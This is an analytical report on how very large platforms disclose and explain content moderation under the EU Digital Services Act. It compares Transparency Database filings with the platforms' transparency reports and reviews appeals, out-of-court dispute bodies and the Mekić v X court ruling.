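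The instructions call for accuracy, precision and recall scores "for automatically removed content", a phrase that makes little sense. If a platform looked only at content its software had removed, there would be no misses to count, so recall would always be 100% and accuracy would always equal precision. None of the platforms in the table reported scores like that, so presumably none took the phrase literally.

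A second part of the template asks platforms to explain in writing, in up to 5,000 characters, the inputs and method behind their scores. It also asks them to describe, where possible, how error rates vary between groups, such as demographic categories or types of products. A good description would let a reader work out what a score means, but the score would still not be comparable with one that another company calculated differently.

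The European Commission said in *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) that the template had standardised reporting, so that people could now easily compare, for example, the volume of moderation decisions. The template standardised the names of the accuracy scores and the file format, but not how platforms measure accuracy.

### Scores by language

Article 42 of the DSA requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy indicators by each official EU language, because software usually performs worse in languages with less training data and an overall score can hide this. If 0.1% of the violations on TikTok were in Maltese and the software missed them all, an overall recall of 0.938 would fall only to 0.937.

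Trujillo and colleagues found that few platforms supplied what the law asks for.

| Platform | Breakdown of accuracy scores |
|---|---|
| Facebook, Instagram | All 24 official languages |
| LinkedIn | 22 languages |
| X | 7 languages |
| Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube | By country |
| Pinterest | None |

The paper is inconsistent about LinkedIn. In the main analysis, LinkedIn reports by language, covering 22 languages, but a later passage criticises it for reporting by country. The first version is more likely to be right, because it gives a specific number of languages and because the paper elsewhere says that only three platforms reported by country. LinkedIn noted that its interface supports only 15 EU languages, so it apparently measured its software's accuracy in some languages that the interface doesn't offer.

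Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content, or can't because of the type of content, so it used countries instead. Countries are a poor substitute for languages because Belgium has three official languages, German is official in several countries, and people post in English everywhere. A low score for Belgium could mean that the software is bad at Dutch, French, German or none of them.

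Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Pinterest gave no breakdown by language because its content is mostly visual. That explanation has some support, because the Commission instructs platforms to leave a violation out of the language scores if it lies only in the images. This exception would not cover violations in captions or in text within a picture.

### Why explanations need an error rate beside them

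A wrong decision can come with the same explanation as a right one, particularly when a platform uses standard wording. TikTok labelled about 154 million decisions as fully automated in the second half of 2025. If 97.6% were correct, about 3.7 million were wrong, and each of those should still have produced a statement of reasons. The user may know the decision was wrong, but neither the user nor a regulator reading the public copy can tell from the statement whether the software makes that mistake rarely or every day.

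The explanation can also be wrong when the decision is right. If TikTok removed a video as misinformation when the real problem was harassment, the removal would still count as correct if the measure were only whether the video broke some rule. Meta defines precision in roughly this way, as the share of the content it acted on that violated its policies. A precision score therefore doesn't show how often explanations are faithful. To measure that, platforms would have to check whether the content broke the rule they cited and whether the software had applied that rule.

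The easiest improvement would be to make platforms publish the four counts in the first table of this section, along with the content they sampled and who judged it. Readers could then calculate any score they wanted. Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check the reports before publication, which could automatically reject impossible combinations like Snapchat's.

Estimating recall properly would take more work, since reviewers have to look for violations among posts that the software left up. A platform needs a sample with about 385 violations to estimate a recall of around 50% to within five percentage points. If 1% of posts break the rules, it would have to review about 38,500 random posts per language, or 924,000 for all 24 languages. At one minute per post, that would take about 15,400 hours per report. This is less than three hours for each moderator TikTok listed in 2023,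 although few of them could review posts in Maltese. Rarer violations would require larger samples, but a platform could reduce the work by reviewing more of the posts that its software flags as suspicious and then weighting the results to correct for this.

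## Comparing the database with the platforms' own reports

Platforms disclose their moderation decisions individually in the Transparency Database and as totals in their transparency reports. If both cover the same decisions, the number of statements in the database should roughly match the totals in the reports. It does for some of the largest platforms, but for others one number is ten or even a hundred times the other.

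### How the comparison works

*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* describes how to compare the two sources. A researcher takes a total from a platform's report, such as the number of comments removed for hate speech in a certain period. The researcher then counts the statements in the database with the same dates, content type and category, and flags any difference. Because the platform supplied both numbers, this tests only whether they are consistent, and it would miss a mistake that the platform made in both places.

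Trujillo and colleagues compared the two disclosures for the second half of 2025, the first period under the common template. They measured each gap as a natural logarithm:

*d* = ln(actions in the report / statements in the database)

TikTok, for example, reported 258.69 million actions that it took on its own initiative under its terms, and filed 169.18 million statements about such actions:

*d* = ln(258.69 / 169.18) = ln(1.529) ≈ 0.42

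Zero means the two counts agree, and a positive value means the report lists more actions. The measure is symmetric, so twice as many actions in the report gives +0.69 and half as many gives −0.69. It can't be calculated if either count is zero.

### Actions on the platforms' own initiative

Most moderation falls into this group. The table shows actions under the platforms' terms, in millions.

| Platform | Database | Report | *d* |
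|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (advertisements) | 48.98 | 48.25 | −0.02 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | +0.05 |
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | −0.07 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | +0.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | +0.42 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | +3.30 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | +3.36 |
| YouTube (user content) | 0.17 | 29.95 | +5.19 |
| X | None | 20.87 | – |

For Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, the number of statements in the database is within 10% of the number of actions in their own reports, which is fairly good for counts this large. YouTube's two counts are within 2% of each other for advertisements, but for user content it reported nearly 180 times as many actions as it filed statements. YouTube can evidently make the counts match for ads, so difficulty is a poor excuse for the mismatch in user content.

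YouTube has the largest gap on the logarithmic measure, but TikTok has the largest in absolute terms. TikTok reported 89.5 million more actions than it submitted to the database, three times YouTube's shortfall. Across the platforms in the table, the reports count 794 million actions and the database contains 625 million, so about a fifth of the reported actions have no public statement. The affected users may still have received their private notices.

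Wrong labels can't explain the widest gaps. Snapchat filed 2.45 million statements of any kind in those six months, so even if every one belonged in this table, its report would still contain eight times as many actions. Apart from its own-initiative ad decisions, YouTube filed about 2.9 million statements, a tenth of the user-content actions it reported. LinkedIn filed 0.18 million statements in total, compared with 4.01 million actions in its report.

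### Actions that followed a notice

Article 16 of the DSA requires services to let anyone submit a notice about content they consider illegal. Notices from trusted flaggers get priority, and platforms record them separately. The next table compares the number of actions that followed each kind of notice.

| Platform | Article 16: database | Article 16: report | Trusted flaggers: database | Trusted flaggers: report |
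|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 186,213 | 155,213 | 809 | 1,116 |
| Instagram | 81,599 | 89,275 | 208 | 476 |
| LinkedIn | 24,570 | 484 | None | None |
| Pinterest | 335 | 1,362 | None | 362 |
| Snapchat | 1,755,538 | 2,961 | 390 | 407 |
| TikTok | 59,412 | 95,993 | 163 | 120 |
| X | None | 388,095 | None | 922 |
| YouTube | 210,933 | 418,761 | 1 | 84 |

The database has 593 times as many Article 16 actions for Snapchat as the company's own transparency report. Snapchat attributed 72% of all its statements to Article 16 notices. A likely explanation is that it filed every removal that began with a user's report as an Article 16 action, even when the report was about ordinary rule-breaking, but counted only formal notices of illegal content in its transparency report. LinkedIn's count is also higher in the database, by a factor of about 50, and might have the same cause. Neither company's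 data can confirm this explanation.

X reported 388,095 actions on Article 16 notices, but Trujillo and colleagues found no matching statements. Labelling may explain part of the gap, because X attributed all of its roughly 220,000 statements to notices of an unspecified kind, and some of the missing actions could be among them. However, almost all of those statements concern synthetic media, and it would be strange if people had sent X hundreds of thousands of notices about little else.

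The platforms reported 3,487 actions involving trusted flaggers but filed only 1,571 statements for them. These figures should be the easiest to reconcile, since they are small enough for a few employees to check by hand. Snapchat's two figures nearly agree, which is an improvement. In their study of the database's first 100 days, Trujillo and colleagues found that Snapchat had filed a few hundred statements citing trusted flaggers before any regulator had appointed one. Snapchat had probably confused them with its own internal programme of the same name.

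### Shares of automated decisions

Two disclosures can agree on the number of actions and still disagree on how the platform took them. To compare shares of automated decisions, Trujillo and colleagues used Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the difference between two proportions *p* and *q*:

*h* = |2 arcsin √*p* − 2 arcsin √*q*|

The measure *h* runs from 0 for equal shares to π (about 3.14) when one share is 0% and the other 100%. The differences were small for Facebook, TikTok and Snapchat, but very large for LinkedIn, YouTube and Pinterest, which all reported much more automation in their own reports than in the statements they filed in the database. YouTube's two counts for advertisements are nearly equal, but *h* for their automated shares is 1.5, the value that shares of 95% and 31% would give.

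Facebook's good result depends on a generous rule used by Trujillo and colleagues, who counted partially automated decisions in the database as automated. Without that rule, Facebook's share of automated decisions in the database would be zero.

Pinterest shows the largest difference, which is hard to reconcile with the same rule. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partially automated, so nearly all of them should count as automated, and the share in its own report could be almost no higher. The calculation may also have required automated detection, which Pinterest hardly ever claims in the database. The paper does not explain this, so its figure for Pinterest should be treated with caution.

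### How late the statements arrive

Platforms must file "without undue delay". The table shows how long they took in the second half of 2025, from moderation decision to filing.

| Platform | Days without any filing (of 184) | Median submission delay |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 0 | Almost 0 days |
| Snapchat | 0 | Almost 0 days |
| Pinterest | 16 | Almost 0 days |
| Facebook | 2 | 0.8 days |
| Instagram | 2 | 0.8 days |
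| YouTube | 0 | 1.0 day |
| TikTok | 36 | 17.6 days |
| X | 52 | 30.9 days |

X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days, then filed the backlog over about three months. Pinterest stopped filing for 16 days in early October but caught up the following week. LinkedIn and Snapchat show that same-day filing is possible, but they filed few statements. Facebook is a better comparison for TikTok, because it filed more statements than TikTok and usually filed them in less than a day.

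X and TikTok have become slower to file statements. In the first 100 days, according to Trujillo and colleagues, X initially filed a week late but soon filed on the day of the decision. TikTok began by filing on the same day, but its average delay later rose to as much as eight days. Start-up problems would not explain a delay that grew over time.

Late filing also complicates the comparison of totals. Trujillo and colleagues counted the statements that platforms sent between July and December 2025, so a decision that TikTok made in late December and filed in January would be in its report but not in the count. TikTok reported about 1.4 million own-initiative actions a day, so a delay of 17.6 days would push about 25 million into January. Decisions made in June and filed in July would offset part of this. Late filing could therefore explain at most a modest part of TikTok's gap of 89.5 million,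 unless its backlog at the end of the year was much longer than usual.

### Instagram's first four reports

In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) examined Instagram's first four transparency reports, which all predate the common template. They checked whether the numbers in each report add up, match other disclosures, and change plausibly from one report to the next.

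For the comparison with the database, they used account terminations.

| Report | Terminations reported | Terminations in the database | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,506,546 | 109,919 | – |
| 2 | 15,360,549 | 9,041,495 | +0.53 |
| 3 | 17,991,379 | 12,560,641 | +0.36 |
| 4 | 18,462,723 | 23,721,798 | −0.25 |

The values of *d* are not from the study. Report 1 has no value of *d* because it covers April to September 2023, and the database opened only at the end of September. Sekwenz and colleagues include the gap of 9.4 million for Report 1 in their table, but it is not evidence of bad reporting because the two counts cover different periods.

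The other gaps are real, and the change of direction in the fourth report is the most informative result. If Instagram had left out a certain kind of termination, the database's count should have stayed below the report's. A changing definition would explain the reversal better. Instagram used the term "account terminations" in its reports and "account restrictions" in the database, and a suspension that a user can still get lifted might count as one but not the other.

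The totals within the reports also had problems. In the first report, Instagram listed 76.3 million content removals, but the named policy categories added up to only 4.9 million. The total's label mentioned "other violations", so the total was more uninformative than wrong. In the next report, Instagram introduced a spam category and put 29.6 million removals in it, so spam probably made up much of the first report's unexplained remainder. By the fourth report, the remainder was about 2%.

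Instagram's total content removals fell by 91% over the four reports, from 76.3 million to 6.8 million. Instagram gave no explanation, so a reader can't tell whether people posted less spam, Instagram removed less of it, or the company started counting it differently.

### The 2024 European elections

Very large platforms also describe their moderation in yearly risk assessments, which contain few totals to compare with the database but do contain claims that can be checked against it. Before the European Parliament elections of 6–9 June 2024, several platforms said they had added monitoring, dedicated teams or new automated tools. If these measures led to more or faster removals, the change should be visible in the database.

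In *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in all 1.58 billion statements that the eight large social media platforms filed for March to October 2024. They plotted the number of decisions per day and the average time between posting and restriction. Neither shifted clearly around the elections or the vote for Commission president on 18 July.

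They then examined several days with unusual peaks. On 10 May, TikTok suspended a large number of accounts for breaking its Community Guidelines, but the statements were too general to show whether the suspensions were related to the elections. On 21 July, YouTube restricted many advertisements for "other restricted businesses". That category includes official government services, which might be relevant to an election, but YouTube had not specified the type of business.

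LinkedIn was the exception. On 11 September it removed many comments as misinformation and labelled them as having negative effects on civic discourse or elections. Shahi and colleagues connected this peak to the elections because of the label and because the comments were about 45 days old, which they took to mean mid-July, between the two votes. But 45 days before 11 September is 28 July, ten days after the second vote. The label is therefore better evidence than the timing, though it could also cover other political topics.

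Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, extended the analysis of the same statements by dividing the eight months into periods before, between and after the two votes and measuring the trend in each. On six of the eight platforms, the number of decisions grew faster between the votes than before them. The changes were modest, with the largest on Facebook. The researchers concluded that the platforms showed no meaningful sign of adaptation.

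They also looked for dates when several platforms' trends changed at once, and tried to match these to news events. Five platforms changed around 29 June, when the EU adopted sanctions against Belarus, and three around 19 July, the day of a worldwide computer outage. This is weak evidence that the events caused the changes, because some major event happens on almost any date, and it is hard to see why an outage would make Facebook remove more posts.

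Tessa and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the null result. The platforms may have thought their existing moderation was sufficient, despite what they wrote in their risk assessments. They may have taken measures that don't produce statements, such as preparing staff. Or they may have moderated differently but filed the results under labels too broad to show the change. Facebook filed its account decisions under section 3.2 of its terms both on ordinary days and on its busiest day, so even a large campaign against election lies might not have shown up in its labels.

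The studies also found errors that can be detected from the database alone. On 10 May 2024, TikTok filed about 12,000 statements according to which it had restricted content before the user posted it. These were only 0.1% of its statements that day, but simple software could have caught them all.

### Why the figures differ

X's disclosures best support the theory that separate teams prepare the report and the database filings. Trujillo and colleagues found X's transparency report detailed and mostly consistent, but its database filings omitted every action taken under its own terms. X published those 20.87 million actions in its report, so it is unlikely to have been trying to hide them. The evidence for Instagram is more direct. According to Sekwenz and colleagues, the company acknowledged in its 2024 risk assessment that its reporting systems were not always fully aligned, and that it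 generated some database filings afterwards from logs rather than directly from the moderation process.

Different definitions probably explain Snapchat's notices and much of the disagreement about automation. Counting rules could also matter. A platform that closes an account with 200 videos might file one statement about the account but report 201 actions. This could explain YouTube's gap for user content, though that is a guess.

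The DSA also exempts bulk commercial spam, so platforms don't have to file statements for removing it, but they may still count the removals in their own reports, as Instagram did. This could create a large gap between the database and the reports without any breach of the DSA. X's first report, which covered 54 days in 2023, listed about 2.05 million actions. Trujillo and colleagues contrasted these with the 466,400 statements X filed in the database's first 100 days. But 1.89 million of the reported actions were against accounts for "platform manipulation and spam". If most of those were exempt, the exemption would explain most of X's shortfall.

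But the exemption would not make X's filings reliable. According to its report, X acted mostly on posts containing violent speech, abuse and harassment, while 99.8% of its statements concerned synthetic media. The exemption can also only reduce the number of actions a platform files, so it cannot explain why Snapchat and LinkedIn filed far more notice-based actions than they reported.

Some platforms may also have left out decisions that they should have filed. Trujillo and colleagues warn that the data cannot distinguish such omissions from honest errors, different readings of the law, counting rules, period boundaries or technical faults. The data also cannot show which of the two disclosures is more accurate, or whether a platform left decisions out of both. Only someone with access to the platform's own logs could settle these questions.

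This warning is right about causes, but the gaps still matter. A researcher who used only the database would conclude that YouTube rarely acts on users' content on its own initiative, while one who used only the report would conclude that it does so about 160,000 times a day.

### What the 2025 harmonisation changed

The common template made the comparison much easier. In 2023, Trujillo and colleagues had to copy figures by hand from reports in different formats, and the periods barely overlapped with the database. Meta's report covered more than five months, almost all before the database opened, while TikTok's covered only September. Now all very large platforms report on the same six months in files that software can read. The European Commission also matched the categories and keywords in the two systems so that researchers could check consistency at scale.

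Easier comparison has not meant better agreement, as the two studies by Trujillo and colleagues show.

| Platform | Reports and database in 2023 | Second half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 45% of removals automated in the report, 95% in the database | Automated shares fairly close, but 89.5 million more actions in the report |
| LinkedIn | 99% automated in the report, 85% in the database | Very large difference in automation; 27 times as many own-initiative actions in the report |
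| Pinterest | Largely consistent | Own-initiative counts within 10%, but the largest difference in automation |
| Facebook, Instagram | Extensive full automation in the reports, none in the database | The same contradiction; own-initiative counts within 10% |
| X | Automation in the report, none in the database | Almost no automation in the database; no statements for own-initiative actions |

The measures differ between the two periods, so the table gives only a rough idea of the trend. It also can't isolate the template's effect, since the platforms may have changed other things at the same time.

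In Pinterest's case, though, the common template may have created the contradiction. Pinterest's 2023 report divided decisions into manual, hybrid and automated, much like the three labels in the database, but the template has no row for hybrid decisions. Pinterest may have counted them as solely automated when it switched to the template.

Some of the remaining problems are trivial. TikTok used country codes for seven of the 24 languages, such as "ie" for Irish instead of "ga", and YouTube supplied a link to a PDF where the template required its number of users. Software could reject such entries, as it already does in the database. It would be harder to agree on definitions of a single action, an Article 16 notice and an automated decision, which a file format cannot settle.

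A well-formatted report can still contain implausible numbers. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Google, its owner, blamed the lack of precise guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices, although the figure covers signed-in users.

The European Commission discussed the discrepancies between the two systems at its workshop on 2 December 2026. Its account, published the next day, describes the database as tracking decisions "almost in real time" and states that the data in both systems must be complete, accurate and comparable. The participants committed to cooperating and publishing the most accurate data possible.

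The account mentions no deadline, no corrections to past filings and no new definitions. Tessa and colleagues had suggested something more concrete, that regulators ask a platform for an explanation whenever its filings don't fit its other claims. The Commission could start with the small numbers and ask YouTube why it filed one statement for 84 trusted flagger actions. The reports for the second half of 2026, due in early 2027, will be the first since the workshop.

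## What affected users are told and how they appeal

Someone whose post has been removed must decide from the platform's notice whether the platform made a mistake and whether to contest the decision. The platform's public figures would be of little use for this, even if they agreed perfectly. The DSA offers three routes for contesting a decision, and users don't have to exhaust one before trying another.

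| Route | Who decides | Binding on the platform | What the user needs from the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform | It is the platform's own decision | Which item, and what in it broke the rule |
| Out-of-court dispute body (Article 21) | An independent body that a national regulator has certified | No | Also the exact rule, since each body accepts only certain disputes |
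| Court | A judge | Yes | Also the dates and extent of the restriction, to prove a breach and a loss |

### What users say about the notices

Many users say they get no explanation at all. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, commissioned interviews and questionnaires with more than 1,800 consumers and 600 business users for *Many users are unfamiliar with their rights on online platforms*. Having an account or content blocked without an explanation was among the three most common complaints. ACM's full report also lists blocking without a reason or any recourse among the situations that users found most annoying. These findings rely on what users reported, and some users may have received a notice too vague for them to consider an explanation.

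The notice must also list the user's options for redress, which the public copy omits. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body certified in Ireland, complained in its *Transparency Report* (2025) that platforms were keeping such bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". It is still asking platforms to mention these bodies in their statements of reasons. TikTok told a network of dispute bodies in August 2025 that it expected to improve its information for users by the end of the year, but did not answer a follow-up in December.

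Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) shows how few users reach this stage. The centre began accepting disputes about Pinterest in September 2025 and had received eight eligible ones by the end of March 2026. Pinterest filed 169 million statements of reasons in the second half of 2025. More users would probably have sought a free review if they had known about it, even though many may not care much about losing a saved picture.

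### Complaining to the platform

Article 20 requires online platforms to let users complain electronically and free of charge for at least six months after a decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint gives it sufficient grounds, and must send the user a reasoned answer. The exemptions are the same as for public filing, so a cloud storage provider must give customers a statement of reasons but doesn't have to offer a complaint system.

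The platform must not decide complaints solely by automated means, and qualified staff must supervise the process. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a question from January, asks the Commission how it enforces this prohibition. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that Meta had announced it would give AI more power to judge accounts and handle appeals, and had later laid off thousands of staff, including people who did that work. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its account bans and let a human review appeals.

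According to The Next Web, Meta replied that the new tools find 10% more violations than its human moderators, with 13% fewer errors. Those figures may well be right, but Article 20 has no exception for accurate software. A human check is also useful in practice because a model reviewing its own decision may repeat the mistake that led to the appeal. Zahn (2026) reports in *Instagram* that Meta says people still take the lead on appeals against suspensions, while users describe rejections that name no specific post. Whether this appeals process complies with the DSA depends on what counts as "solely" automated, a problem that also affects the automation labels. Users cannot tell from a standard rejection how much a person contributed to the decision.

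### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission. Even at 13 million statements a day, the rate in November 2023, platforms would have made about 9.5 billion decisions in that time, so users appealed fewer than 2%. The people who appealed probably had better cases than those who didn't, so the 30% reversal rate is not a reliable estimate of how often platforms get decisions wrong.

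The table shows that the reversal rate reveals little. It assumes that a platform restricts a million items, that users appeal 17,000 of these decisions (1.7%), and that the platform correctly reverses 5,100 of those (30%) and correctly upholds the rest.

| Share of all restrictions that were wrong | Wrongly restricted users who appealed | Rightly restricted users who appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 1.2% |
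| 10% | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

All three rows produce the same published figures. The reversal rate equals the error rate only in the last row, where users with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. The only firm conclusion is that at least 5,100 of the million restrictions, or about 0.5%, were wrong.

Even that assumes the platform judges every appeal correctly. A hurried reviewer may reject a good complaint, and a platform may restore an item because the user has since corrected it, whether or not the first decision was right.

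A low reversal rate is equally ambiguous. It could mean that the platform rarely makes mistakes, that its reviewers tend to confirm the first decision, or that users can't work out what to write in an appeal.

### Meta's complaint forms

The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta did not allow Facebook and Instagram users to challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 24 October 2025). EUbusiness reported that this was because users did not appear to be able to explain their appeals or add supporting evidence. For example, someone who had lost a Facebook page could not attach a document to prove that the page was theirs.

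Meta denied breaking the law and said it had already changed its appeals tools to comply with the DSA. The Commission based its case partly on users' experiences. The Irish regulator had passed on dozens of complaints, according to *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems* reports that Commission officials spoke of "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms.

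If the preliminary finding was right, users appealing to Meta could only request a second look. The reviewer had the same post and rule as before, and no argument from the user. A specific explanation would have been of limited use at this stage because the user could not have responded to it.

The case ended in a settlement. The European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, published on 30 November 2026, announced that Meta's commitments were legally binding and that the company had four months, until the end of March 2027, to implement them. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta will add a text box where users can explain their complaint and will let them attach up to three files. Most of the other commitments make it easier to report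 illegal content, for example by cutting the number of clicks from between 11 and 20 to two.

Meta's commitments on appeals do not cover what it tells users about the original decision. A user who knows only that a post violated the "terms of use" will soon have a text box for their appeal, but will have little to respond to. They can say that the post was harmless, or guess which rule Meta applied and argue that the post did not break it. Evidence will help most where the dispute is about a fact the user can prove, such as who owns a page.

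It is also unclear who will read the new text. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, wants Meta to explain who will check the evidence and what part automation will play, and wants the Commission to push for deadlines for lifting wrongful suspensions (quoted in Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). The group has documented more than 360 cases in EU countries in 2026, and the account holders say their attempts to get redress under the DSA have largely failed.

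The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case does not mean it found that Meta fully complies with the rules on reporting content. The Commission can open new proceedings, but none are currently open on Meta's content moderation or complaint procedures.

### Taking the case to a dispute body

Under Article 21, a user can ask any certified dispute body that covers the platform, subject and language to review a decision. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists nine such bodies. The review is usually free or cheap for the user, and the platform pays all the fees if the user wins. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow the body's decision.

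A user who takes a dispute to an outside body needs to know the ground for the decision as well as the facts. Appeals Centre Europe, for instance, judges whether a decision was consistent with the platform's own policies, and does not take cases about illegal content, copyright, impersonation or hacked accounts. Someone whose notice mentions only a violation of the terms may not know whether the centre can help. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, declared 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible. In about half of those 4,281 cases, the reason was that it considered the dispute outside the scope of Article 21.

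Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. Facebook and Instagram accounted for about four-fifths of the eligible disputes. The centre took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute. The table shows the three main types of dispute.

| Type of dispute | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Overturned after seeing the content |
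|---|---|---|---|
| Account suspended | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| User's content removed | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Reported content left up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

The centre's headline figure is that it disagreed with platforms in 59% of cases. Most of those cases came from people who wanted a platform to remove somebody else's post, and many came from organisations that submit hate speech cases in bulk. For restricted users, the relevant figures are 52% and 35%. Neither is an error rate, for the same reason that the 30% is not. The 35% is also based only on the few suspensions for which platforms chose to supply the content or could find it.

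### When the platform doesn't send the content

The centre made about 10,300 decisions. In 72% of them, it never received the content and issued a default decision, which is a procedural ruling in the user's favour made without any independent review of the post.

Suspensions are the worst case. The centre asks the platform for the last post that led to the suspension, which a specific statement of reasons would have identified. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, even though the user has supplied all the information the platforms agreed was necessary. Others send something else, such as the user's profile bio.

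When a platform does send the post, the centre can settle a dispute by checking the post against one rule. TikTok suspended a Dutch user under its rules on violence, and the centre agreed because the post praised throwing a brick into someone's home. In a Romanian case about hate speech, the centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision.

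Platforms may fail to send content for reasons other than obstructing the review. YouTube sent nothing during the period of the centre's first report, and told Courthouse News that it could not share users' data without an agreement that protected their privacy. It has since signed one with the centre and begun to send content. Eder, Russo and colleagues write in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that some platforms have trouble locating the data because they find it hard to track a moderation decision from start to finish. A platform that cannot reconstruct a decision for a dispute body probably did not give the user a very specific explanation originally.

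Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. But their figures are consistent with those of Appeals Centre Europe. In cases where User Rights expected the platform to supply the restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions on the basis of missing information. Another body, the Central European Appeals Hub in Slovakia, received submissions, but some were brief, standardised or abstract. Platforms are evidently vague in these disputes as well as in their notices.

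The bodies' success rates require as much care to interpret as the platforms' reversal rates. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 59% at Appeals Centre Europe because it covers more than full reviews. In cases where User Rights examined the substance, it disagreed with the platform 72.1% of the time. Appeals Centre Europe's own rate would be 88% if it counted its default decisions as disagreements.

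Platforms often don't carry out decisions that favour users. User Rights measured how often its users got what they wanted, because the platform either gave way early or carried out the decision. The share was 69% at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and below 7% at Meta's platforms. Meta may treat other bodies differently. RTÉ noted that, in the centre's first report, Meta had implemented around half of the decisions it responded to. The centre still doesn't get consistent data on what platforms do with its decisions.

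Incentives help explain why platforms withhold posts from dispute bodies. A platform that withholds the post loses the dispute and has to pay the fee, but it can still leave the account suspended. For a large company, that may be cheaper than retrieving the post and defending the decision. Making default decisions binding would weaken this incentive, though it would also restore some accounts that deserved suspension. A milder option would be to require the platform to identify the offending post in the original notice, so that the user could give it to the dispute body.

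### Going to court

The first known court ruling on Article 17 concerned a user who received almost no explanation. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a legal academic and privacy activist in Amsterdam, learned from other users that they could no longer find his account on X. He had shared a news report about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's software flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account. His posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who did not follow him.

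Mekić sued without a lawyer, under a European procedure for claims of up to €5,000. X argued that it had explained the restriction in three messages. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) examined each in its judgment of 5 July.

| Date | What X wrote | The court's view |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2023 | A specialist would review the request and might reply | Contained nothing that Article 17 requires |
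| 14 November 2023 | Automated mechanisms analyse posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation and may restrict their reach | No proof that it arrived, and far too general anyway |
| 12 January 2024 | The post had triggered a temporary restriction, now lifted, and had broken no rule | Did not give the extent of the restriction or the routes of redress |

The court's view of the November message is most relevant to standard wording. In that message, X described its policy area and its use of automation, but not the post or the measure it took. TikTok's explanation for the misinformation video is similarly general, although TikTok did state the restriction and name a rule.

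X also argued that it could not reasonably send such explanations, given the number of messages on its platform. The court replied that X could not use its size as an excuse, that it had not substantiated the difficulty, and that the DSA sets a higher standard for large platforms. The ruling came from a local judge in a small claim, so other courts may decide differently.

The court found that X had breached Article 17 but gave Mekić no remedy for it. It refused to issue a formal declaration because Mekić now knew the reason for X's decision and had claimed no harm from the breach. It also refused to order a proper statement of reasons because Mekić, having already gone to court, no longer needed the missing information on redress. A platform could therefore withhold an explanation until a user sues, supply it during the case, and face no consequence under Article 17 unless the user can prove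 a loss.

The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the period of the restriction. *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (Leerssen, 2024) called this the first damages award under the DSA, but the court based it on breach of contract. X's terms allowed it to withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason, which the court considered unfair to consumers. The most expensive part of the judgment for X was a separate order to give Mekić an effective point of contact or pay €100 a day, up to €100,000.

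In a separate case, the same court ordered X to give Mekić access to information about how it had processed his personal data, and the dispute was still in court in March 2025, according to Universiteit Leiden (2025). Courts have not yet settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA themselves or must leave this to the authorities, according to the legal scholar Peers. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says its investigations in 2025 focused mainly on poor implementation of the duties on notices, statements of reasons and complaints.

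### Whether explanations help users

The best-known research on this question predates the DSA and comes from Reddit, where volunteer moderators run the communities and decide whether to explain a removal. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million posts and found that users who received an explanation were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that cannot write each one by hand.

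In a survey the same year, *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?*, Jhaver and colleagues questioned 907 Reddit users a few hours after their posts were removed. Only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again.

Neither study was an experiment. Moderators who explain removals may also run friendlier communities with clearer rules, which could account for some of the difference. The explanations on Reddit also often concerned a community's own norms, such as how to format a title, which are easier to explain and follow than a rule on harassment.

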